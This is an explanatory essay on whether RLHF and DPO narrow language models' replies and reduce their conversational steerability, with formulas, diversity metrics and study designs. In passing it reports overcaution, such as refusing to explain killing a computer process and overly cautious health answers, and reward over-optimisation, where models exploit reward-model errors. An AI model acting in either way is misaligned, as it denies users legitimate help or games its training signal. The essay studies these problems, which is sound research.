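# Does preference-based fine-tuning make language models less flexible in conversation?

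## What preference-based fine-tuning does and what over-alignment means

Preference-based fine-tuning, or preference training for short, adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two or more replies is better. It is one of the main steps that turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat assistant. Critics think developers often carry it too far, producing an assistant that has a small stock of replies and adapts poorly as a conversation develops. One name for this complaint is over-alignment.

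An invented exchange illustrates the critics' concern. Someone asks an assistant for help cooking dinner for their parents' anniversary. The assistant immediately sends a three-course menu for six, with a shopping list and a timetable. A friend would probably have asked how many people were coming and whether any of them avoided meat. When the user mentions that their mother is vegetarian, the assistant replaces the lamb with a mushroom tart and sends the whole plan again in the same layout, still without asking how many people are coming.

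Many people would be happy with that menu, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. The claim to test is that preference training caused the assistant to behave like this, and that the same model with less of that training, or none, would have adjusted better to the person it was talking to. Three complaints are easy to confuse: the assistant's replies may vary little, it may be unable to change its approach when the conversation requires it, and the conversation may be worse as a result. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

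### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method grew out of work on video games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't easily write down a score for it. The system shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says the two can't be compared. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give each moment of behaviour a number, so that the clip with the larger total is the one the person probably chose. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The agent's new behaviour supplies new clips, and new judgements keep the predictor up to date.

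The link between numbers and choices is a standard one, the Bradley–Terry model. If clips A and B have total predicted rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \sigma(R_A - R_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference matters. Equal totals predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

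On a set of simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing score, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. None of these experiments involved language, so this paper can be cited as the method's origin, but it provides no evidence about whether the method makes dialogue less flexible.

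In a side experiment relevant to later work, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start and trained the predictor only on those (offline training). The predictor captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised that part behaved strangely. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The comparisons came from the game's real score, not from people, so careless judges can't explain the behaviour. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

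### The language-model pipeline

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the procedure they used at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Most later accounts start from this procedure.

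1. Take a base model, in this case GPT-3. Base models continue text and don't reliably answer it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.
2. Pay people to write good replies and train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it used about 13,000 prompts.
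3. Have the model produce several replies to the same prompt and ask people to rank them. Labellers saw between four and nine replies at a time, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons.
4. Fit a reward model to those comparisons with the same logistic rule as above. It takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number.
5. Let the model write replies to a further 31,000 prompts, score each one with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

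Steps 3 to 5 are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The last step has a brake on it. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives that reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model from step 2 gave it. The quantity that training maximises is, on average,

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

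If training has made a reply ten times as likely, its penalty is about $2.3\lambda$. The log ratio, averaged over the model's own replies, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, so the whole term is called the KL penalty. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the model closer to that starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It helps prevent the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent text without it.

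Labellers preferred replies from the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Critics of preference training have to weigh any drawbacks against this large benefit.

Each round of reinforcement learning ends after one prompt and one reply. The reward model therefore scores a clarifying question about the anniversary dinner only as a reply in its own right, and the better menu it would have made possible one turn later adds nothing to the score. Ouyang and colleagues also asked labellers to infer what the writer of a prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which are presumably the ones where a question would have been the best reply. These details suggest how the training could discourage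 questions, but they don't show that it does.

### Dropping the reward model, or dropping the preferences

Reinforcement learning of this kind is expensive and fiddly, and many developers now use something simpler. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can pursue the same objective, KL penalty included, by training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Their starting point is that the penalised objective has a known best solution, a formula for the ideal model's probabilities in terms of the reward. Turned around, the formula gives the reward in terms of the probabilities: $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry rule looks only at differences between two replies to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$,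 the loss to minimise is then

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. It needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to generate text during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on controlling sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, but the dialogue was single-turn, so here too the training did not reward a model for what happened later in a conversation.

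In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, somewhat like the setup that led to endless volleys in Pong. How much this matters for text seems to depend on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared continuing feedback with feedback gathered once at the start. Labellers preferred the summariser trained with continuing feedback 71% of the time, but for the style tasks it made no real difference.

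Verifiable-reward training uses much of the same machinery as preference-based fine-tuning, but its reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The model is rewarded when its answer to a mathematics problem is right, or when its reply meets a constraint that a program can check. This training has its own side effects. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists several, including fewer abstentions, poorer calibration and some drift away from instructions. An assistant that rushes to answer when it should have held back might therefore have picked up the habit from this stage rather than from preference-based fine-tuning.

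Current models have usually gone through several kinds of training, so it is hard to attribute a change in their behavior to any one of them. According to Lambert, the Tulu 3 recipe used roughly a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose recipe others copied, finished with a round of training that combined checkable rewards with preference reward models. Lambert also reports that many teams training reasoning models have removed the KL penalty, partly because checkable rewards are harder to exploit. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant therefore tests the combined effect of post-training (everything done to a base model to make it an assistant), not just the effect of preference training.

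### Four things called over-alignment

The word "over-alignment" has no settled definition and is used for at least four different problems. The simplest is excessive caution. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, a position paper about health questions, uses the word for overly cautious answers and argues that they can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another example is refusing to explain how to "kill" a computer process, a well-known failure from 2023. In the dinner example, an overly cautious assistant would decline to suggest lamb because undercooked meat is dangerous.

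Another is reward over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained against it for long enough learns to exploit its errors. The score keeps rising while real quality improves, levels off and then falls. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers to optimise an early version of their reward model to increasing degrees, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

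Human labels are too expensive for tracing that curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model whose verdicts counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimised language models against the smaller ones. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

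$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. On this curve the peak lies at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and a model that travels about 2.7 times that far has lost everything it gained. Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better gold scores. The KL penalty turned out to work much like stopping early: it halted the model sooner on the same curve and did not give it a better one. Lambert credits the penalty with more than this, writing that it reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues' data don't bear that out, though they warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. Getting rid of the reward model is no escape either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and others later found the same rise and fall in direct methods.

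Over-optimisation and repetitiveness are separate problems. An over-optimised model might still produce many different responses, all of which score higher than they deserve. A model might also give every user the same response without being over-optimised, if that response is excellent and deserves its high score.

Narrowing is a fall in the range of outputs that a model gives to the same prompt. For example, a model asked a hundred times for an anniversary dinner menu might write an excellent one each time but include lamb in ninety of them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that preference training reduced variety in earlier studies, but reports that collapse isn't guaranteed and that some models are too varied on some data. Researchers also disagree about the cause, including the role of the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty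 partly to protect variety, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it in the same way. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) instead attributes the loss of variety to the penalty, arguing that it biases models strongly towards majority preferences.

The remaining problem is loss of in-context steerability, which is how well a model changes its behaviour in response to instructions, examples or other information in the conversation. If the user opens by saying, "Ask me whatever you need to know before you suggest anything," a steerable assistant asks questions first. It may do so even if its default behaviour, meaning what it does when the prompt asks for nothing in particular, is to suggest lamb nine times out of ten. Conversely, an assistant that produces a hundred different menus might ignore the instruction and send one of them straight away.

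The argument about flexibility in conversation is mainly about narrowing and steerability, and much of it depends on whether narrowing also causes a loss of steerability. Users can't see narrowing in a single conversation, since someone planning one dinner sees one menu and cannot know that the other ninety-nine would have been much the same. They will notice a loss of steerability straight away if the assistant keeps planning for six after they have said there will be four.

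## How narrowing and inflexibility are measured

Researchers measure narrowing by sending a model the same prompt many times, often 16, and comparing the replies. To measure inflexibility, they change something in the conversation and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that much of the evidence on narrowing comes from neutral prompts. These prompts show a model's default behaviour but not whether a user could have changed it.

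### Comparing replies to one prompt

Token entropy is the measure closest to the model's inner workings. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $p(v)$. The entropy of the step is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06.

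Average token entropy can be a poor guide to the variety of whole replies. Suppose a model writes a 300-token dinner menu and, at one token, is equally likely to choose any of ten main courses. That choice adds less than 0.01 to the average entropy but leads to ten different dinners. Another model might suggest lamb every time but be equally likely to write "lovely" or "delicious" wherever either word fits, which raises the average. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures variety in both tokens and whole replies after each training step, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

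Other measures start from the finished replies. The simplest pools all the replies to a prompt and counts distinct word sequences, from single tokens up to runs of five. Longer text repeats itself more, so dividing the number of distinct sequences by the total would penalise long replies. The usual correction, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, divides instead by the number of distinct items that random draws would produce. With $U$ distinct sequences among $T$ in total, and a vocabulary of size $V$, the score is

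$$\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}.$$

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much replies differ in meaning. A separate neural network converts each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of replies. It is 0 when all the replies have the same embedding and close to 1 when they have little in common.

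Another measure is based on whether replies contradict each other. For a pair of sentences from different replies, a classifier estimates the probability that one implies the other and the probability that they conflict. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives a similarity score, and the measure is 1 minus the average score. Values near 0 mean that the replies imply one another, values near 1 that they are logically unrelated, and values above 1 that they conflict more than they agree. Conflict can reflect either a range of viewpoints or incoherence. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that one model's answers on contested topics contradicted each other on balance, but could not tell which of the two was the reason.

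### The Vendi score

The Vendi score measures the effective number of different replies in a set. Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted it from ecology in *The Vendi Score*. On the ecologists' measure, a wood with ten equally common tree species scores ten, and a wood that is nearly all oak scores only slightly above one.

To calculate the score for $n$ replies, first choose a function that gives the similarity of any two of them, with 1 for a reply compared with itself. (The function must be positive semidefinite, a technical condition that cosine similarity meets.) Put the similarities in an $n \times n$ matrix, divide by $n$, and find the eigenvalues $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

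$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i\log\mu_i\Big).$$

The calculation is easy when replies fall into clean groups, with similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The non-zero eigenvalues are then just each group's share of the replies. If all 16 menus are alike, the only non-zero eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If eight are lamb and eight are fish, the eigenvalues are ½ and ½, the entropy is $\log 2$, and the score is 2. If fifteen are lamb and one is vegetarian, the entropy is

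$$-\tfrac{15}{16}\log\tfrac{15}{16}-\tfrac{1}{16}\log\tfrac{1}{16}\approx 0.234,$$

and the score is about 1.26. There are two kinds of menu in that sample, but the score treats it as much closer to one.

Average pairwise distance, worked out for the same clean groups, behaves differently:

| How 16 replies divide | Vendi score | Average pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1 | 0 |
| 15 and 1 | 1.26 | 0.13 |
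| 8 and 8 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Four groups of 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Eight groups of 2 | 8 | 0.93 |
| All different | 16 | 1 |

When a model goes from eight kinds of reply to sixteen, its Vendi score doubles, but the average distance between its replies barely changes. Friedman and Dieng criticise average-distance measures for this loss of sensitivity. A model that gives many kinds of reply could therefore lose half of them with little change in its average embedding distance.

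*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the Vendi score to a family with an adjustable order $q$, which lets researchers choose how much rare replies count. For $q$ other than 1, the score is $(\sum_i \mu_i^q)^{1/(1-q)}$, and the original Vendi score is the case $q=1$. Orders below 1 give rare groups more weight. For the 15/1 split, order ½ gives 1.48 and order 2 gives 1.13. A low order is better suited to detecting the loss of minority viewpoints, although the studies discussed here generally report the original score.

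Real replies don't fall into clean groups, so their Vendi score depends heavily on the similarity function. Suppose sixteen different menus are all three-course dinners in the same format, which gives any two of them a similarity of 0.5. Their Vendi score is about 7, not 16. An embedding model that gave less weight to format would produce a higher score for the same menus, so Vendi scores based on different embeddings aren't comparable.

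The results also depend on how researchers sample responses. If a model produces a menu 1% of the time, about 85% of sets of sixteen responses will not include one. Researchers also choose a temperature, a setting that favors the most likely tokens when low and spreads the choices more widely when high. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for their base model, to keep conditions equal across models. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled at 1. Comparing models within each of these studies is safer than comparing numbers between them.

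### More varied words, less varied meaning

Measures of wording and measures of meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues followed the open Olmo 3 models through successive training stages. On story prompts, one reasoning model's distinct-sequence score, a measure of wording, rose from 0.23 before post-training to 0.80 after it, while its embedding distance, a measure of meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

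For example, one menu might offer "slow-roasted shoulder of lamb with rosemary" and another "a tender joint of spring lamb, scented with herbs". The two descriptions share almost no word sequences, but they describe the same dish. The distinct-sequence score also depends on repetition within each reply, because it pools all the text. If a base model often repeats its own phrases and post-training stops this, the score will rise even if every reply now tells the same story. This may explain part of the rise in the Olmo result.

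The opposite pattern occurs in computer code. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that preference-trained models wrote programs with less varied wording and structure, but that what the programs did was no less varied. The claim that preference training reduces diversity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of diversity.

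It also needs to specify whether the variety is among replies to one prompt or among replies to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues measured both, using 500 prompts and 16 replies to each. Write $D$ for any of the variety measures above and $O_i$ for the set of replies to prompt $i$. Variety within prompts is the average

$$\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(O_i),$$

and variety across prompts is $D$ applied to a single set that contains one reply to each prompt. An assistant that always suggests lamb for anniversaries and always suggests soup for colds has little variety within prompts but plenty across them. An assistant that answers every question with the same five bullet points has lost variety across prompts as well. This second kind of loss is closer to what critics mean by inflexibility, because the input has changed and the output has not changed enough.

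On a summarisation task, Kirk and colleagues found that outputs for the same prompt were much less varied after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, while outputs for different prompts were only slightly less varied. The distinct-sequence and embedding measures showed both effects, but the contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference. In initial tests on instruction-following, which is closer to chat, they found no meaningful differences in variety. They suspected that the measures were the reason, since these work best on short texts, and noted that RLHF models tend to write longer replies, which can distort the scores. The instruction-following result is therefore weak evidence that variety was unchanged.

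### Whether the lost replies were worth having

Variety scores don't measure the quality of the replies a model has stopped giving. A model narrows whether it stops suggesting raw chicken or vegetarian food, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. Random strings of tokens would score very well on most of these measures. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

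Several studies measure validity and diversity together. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 replies to each of 22 prompts with many checkable answers and counted the distinct valid ones, a number they call the yield. They removed only exact duplicates, so a trivially reworded answer could count as new. Shypula and colleagues use a similar measure called effective semantic diversity. One version divides the number of valid replies with different meanings by the number of replies sampled. A program is valid if it runs on every test input and returns something, and two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs.

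Scoring models by the number of different usable responses, as a share of all responses, can reverse a ranking. Suppose a base model writes sixteen menus, of which five are usable and all different, while an assistant writes sixteen usable menus of seven different kinds. The base model's usable menus are more varied, since none repeats another. But the assistant scores higher, 7/16 against 5/16, and gives the user more to choose from.

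Shypula and colleagues also define a pairwise version for programs, which counts a working program and a broken one as different. As a result, eight identical working programs and eight broken ones score 0.53, the same as sixteen working programs split evenly between two solutions. Their version for stories avoids this problem by multiplying each pair's difference by the quality of both stories, as judged by a language model.

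When answers can be marked right or wrong, Karouzos and colleagues calculate embedding distance twice, once for all answers and once for only the correct ones. The difference shows how much of the variety came from mistakes. Dinner menus and advice can't be marked this way, and a simple count of valid replies would fall by the same amount whether a model stopped suggesting its only vegetarian menu or one of two lamb menus. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can detect narrowing but can't identify which perspectives have disappeared.

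### Testing whether a model can change course

The most direct way to test steerability is to give a model opposite instructions and check whether it can follow both. Dierking and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. They instructed the model to put personal autonomy first in one condition and to do the opposite in the other. They presented the two actions in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so that a tendency to choose the first option wouldn't affect the result. The model passed a question only if it favoured the requested action under both instructions.

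With both required, a model that always picks the individualist action fails every question, even though it follows half of the instructions without adapting at all. A neutral version of each question, with no instruction about values, measures default behaviour separately. Dierking and colleagues use the two scores to ask whether training changes only the default or steerability as well.

They also tested recognition by asking the model which of the two actions expresses a given value. If a model can identify the individualist action but doesn't choose it when told to, it is failing to follow an instruction it can interpret. If it can't identify the action, it may no longer be able to tell what the instruction calls for. These failures would probably need different remedies.

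The instructions in this test are unusually clear. In most conversations nobody announces a governing principle, and the assistant has to work out what someone wants from what they have said so far. Sorensen and colleagues get closer to this by giving a model examples from one source, such as a person's answers to earlier survey questions, and measuring how well it predicts the next one. With a task description $z$ and earlier answers $y_0,\dots,y_{k-1}$, the prediction loss for the next answer is

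$$-\log p(y_k \mid z, y_0,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the person's actual answer a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish learning what a particular person is like from using examples to remind a model of a skill it already has, such as translation. Because a model might be good at using such reminders but bad at learning about a person, they ran the same procedure on tasks with a single correct answer for comparison.

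Prediction loss is an imperfect measure of flexibility because it rises sharply when a model is confident and wrong. On one set of survey answers about values, the released version of Google's Gemma 3 model was right 40.4% of the time and its base model 42.1%, but their losses were 4.10 and 1.50. Much of that difference in loss presumably reflects how sure the released model was when it was wrong, rather than how little it had learned from the examples. The reported figures are also averages over different numbers of examples. Measuring how much the loss falls with each added example would be a better test of adaptation, since a model could start with a higher loss and still learn just as quickly.

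### Rate and placement

To measure whether an assistant checks that it has understood, which neither test does, researchers look at grounding acts, the things speakers do to establish that they understand each other. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied three in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*: clarifying what someone said ("Do you mean dinner at home?"), acknowledging it ("I see"), and asking a follow-up question ("What do they like to eat?"). They took transcripts of emotional support, teaching and persuasion. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts, and the researchers compared the model's message with the human one at the same turn.

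One result is the rate, meaning how often the model uses each act. Another is placement, meaning whether it uses them at the same points as the human did. Shaikh and colleagues measure placement with Cohen's kappa, which is agreement beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed share of turns on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

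Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose that over 100 turns the human and the model each ask 28 questions, and that 8 of these fall at the same turns. The human alone asks at 20 turns, the model alone at another 20, and neither asks at the remaining 52. They agree on $8+52=60$ turns, so $p_o=0.60$. If each had scattered 28 questions at random, expected agreement would be $0.28^2+0.72^2\approx 0.597$. Kappa is therefore

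$$\frac{0.60-0.5968}{1-0.5968}\approx 0.01.$$

The model asks exactly as many questions as the human, but the timing of its questions matches the human's no better than chance. In the dinner example, it might ask about dessert wine but never ask how many people are coming.

The gap between rate and placement also appears in real data, though it is smaller. In the emotional-support conversations, an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-instruct, asked follow-up questions in 29% of its messages and human supporters did so in 28% of theirs, but kappa between the two was only 0.22. When Shaikh and colleagues compared humans with each other on the same kind of conversation, kappa averaged about 0.375. If two people each asked 28 questions per 100 turns, that kappa would mean they asked about 15 of them at the same turns. A reasonable target for a model's kappa is therefore well below 1.

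A good question does not count as agreement under kappa if the model asks it one turn later than the human did. For rare acts such as clarification, a handful of turns can decide the result. The method also returns to the human transcript after every message, so the model never receives an answer to its own question. This means the method can show that a model asks at unusual moments, but not whether asking helped.

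### What different study designs show about cause

To show that preference training caused a change, a study has to compare the right models, however accurate its measure is. Existing studies vary greatly in how well their comparisons isolate the effect of that training.

The weakest design compares a base model with the released assistant built from it, as Sorensen and colleagues did with models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It can show that post-training as a whole had an effect, but it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other stages. The two models also often need different prompts. Sorensen and colleagues tried three prompt formats on the released models and reported the best, so an awkward prompt is less likely to explain those models' poor results.

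Comparing released models by training method gives limited evidence about the effect of each method. For Llama 2, Shypula and colleagues compare a base model, supervised and DPO versions from the Tulu project, and an RLHF version from Meta. Meta didn't start from the Tulu model or use the same data, so a difference between the supervised and RLHF versions can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

A better design is to measure the same model after each stage of its training. Karouzos and colleagues did this with Olmo 3, whose developers released the intermediate checkpoints, and Kirk and colleagues compared their summarisation model before and after RLHF. If variety falls between the supervised checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint, the DPO stage caused the fall, though the cause could be the training method or the data used with it. A small drop may mean that DPO does little to reduce variety, or that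 supervised fine-tuning had already left little to remove.

Controlled runs provide stronger evidence about cause. Researchers train the model themselves and change only the training pressure, meaning how long training lasts or how weak the KL penalty is. Dierking and colleagues varied both, using training data that always favoured one side of a disagreement. They ran supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF and DPO. An effect that appears under all three can't be specific to learning from preferences. Shaikh and colleagues saved ten checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and ten during DPO, and tracked how placement changed during each. Successive checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so ten of them are weaker evidence than ten separate runs would be.

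This control makes the experiment less realistic. Dierking and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions with a deliberately one-sided signal, and they say the set-up isn't meant to represent deployed models, whose training mixes many goals. Their experiment can show that a certain kind of training pressure reduces steerability, but not that commercial assistants have received enough of it to matter.

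Testing whether conversations actually get worse requires trials with human partners. The ideal trial would randomly assign people to versions of one model that differ only in how much preference training they have had, then measure whether people got what they needed. It would be better than every other design because it would isolate the effect of preference training and measure the outcome users care about. A human trial with a poor comparison loses that advantage. Shypula and colleagues cite an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which essays written with help from an RLHF-tuned model were less varied than essays written with help from a base model. This experiment again compared a base model with a finished assistant, so preference training was not the only difference, and it measured how varied the essays were, not how well the model worked with its partner.

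## The view that optimising a preference score narrows a model by design

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the best solution to the training objective is itself narrow. On their account, even a developer with unlimited computing power, a reward model that predicts people's preferences perfectly and a training algorithm that always finds the best solution would often end up with a model that lacks some of the variety people value. If they are right, improving these won't restore the variety, and developers will have to change the objective or its settings.

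### The best solution to the objective

RLHF trains the model to maximise its average reward minus the KL penalty. The model that does this best has a known formula, which is also the optimum for DPO:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the ideal model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. As before, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its total over all possible replies turns it into probabilities. The objective equals a constant minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, so it is largest when the two are identical. Training therefore pushes the model towards a particular spread of replies, and the question is how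 wide that spread is.

Many papers use $\beta$ for $\lambda$, but Dierking and colleagues use $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$, so their "larger $\beta$" means a weaker penalty. All values below are for $\lambda$.

### How a small preference becomes a fixed habit

Suppose an assistant can respond to the anniversary-dinner request with a menu, or first ask how many people are coming. The starting model is equally likely to do either, and the reward model scores one reply 0.1 higher. The odds in favour of that reply at the optimum are $\exp(0.1/\lambda)$.

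| $\lambda$ | Odds for the favoured reply | Its share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that the same gap gives odds of more than $10^{43}$ to 1 when $\lambda = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting. The formula applies equally to answering and asking, so if the reward model scored the question 0.1 higher, the same training would produce an assistant that nearly always asks.

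A gap of 0.1 is tiny. Under the Bradley–Terry rule it means that 52.5% of raters prefer one reply and 47.5% prefer the other. The model reproduces that split at $\lambda = 1$ and exaggerates it at every lower value. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* derives the general result for two competing replies. If a share $p$ of raters prefer $y$, then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p^{1/\lambda}.$$

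The paper puts typical values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which means raising the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer a reply and the starting model has no preference, the optimal model at $\lambda = 0.1$ gives that reply 99.9999% of the time. If only 51% prefer it, the optimal model gives it 60% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 98% of the time at $\lambda = 0.01$.

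Whether this is a fault depends on why raters disagree. They disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference data used for that paper's chat experiments, and much of this may be random error, according to the paper. If so, exaggerating the majority preference works like taking a vote and gives a better answer than copying the split. But if 49% of people really would rather have a question first, the model has learned to give nearly half of its users the reply they like less. The reward model's errors also matter, because a spurious gap of 0.1 has the same effect as a real one. So does a gap caused by raters' mild preference for familiar text (typicality bias).

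There are two reasons not to read the table as a forecast for real assistants. First, only the ratio $r/\lambda$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\lambda$, and the effect of a small $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Second, the formula shows the direction in which training pushes the model, but training usually stops well short of the optimum, which preserves some of the variety that further training would have removed.

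### Why rare replies stay rare

If two replies have the same reward, the exponential terms cancel and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Suppose the starting model answers immediately 90% of the time, asks a question first 1% of the time and writes something useless the remaining 9% of the time. Answers and questions both earn a reward of 1, and useless replies earn 0. With a weak penalty, the ideal model drops the useless replies and divides their share in the old proportions. It then answers immediately 98.9% of the time and asks first only 1.1% of the time, even though both kinds of reply earn the same reward.

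Exact ties are normal in verifiable-reward training, where every correct answer gets the same score. They should be uncommon in preference training because a reward model gives finely graded scores.

When the rare reply has the higher reward, $\lambda$ determines which reply is more common after training. Suppose the starting model asks one question for every 99 immediate answers, but 60% of raters prefer the question. The ideal model asks 1.5% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, 37% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 97% at $\lambda = 0.05$. The two replies are equally likely only when $\lambda$ equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the starting ratio, about 0.088 here. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a small simulation with two good outcomes. They predicted that the preferred outcome would switch at 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

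At $\lambda = 1$, the model's outputs barely reflect what 60% of the raters wanted. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this problem preference collapse. They show that the model inherits the starting model's bias even if the reward model is perfect, and that replacing the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the starting model doesn't solve the problem.

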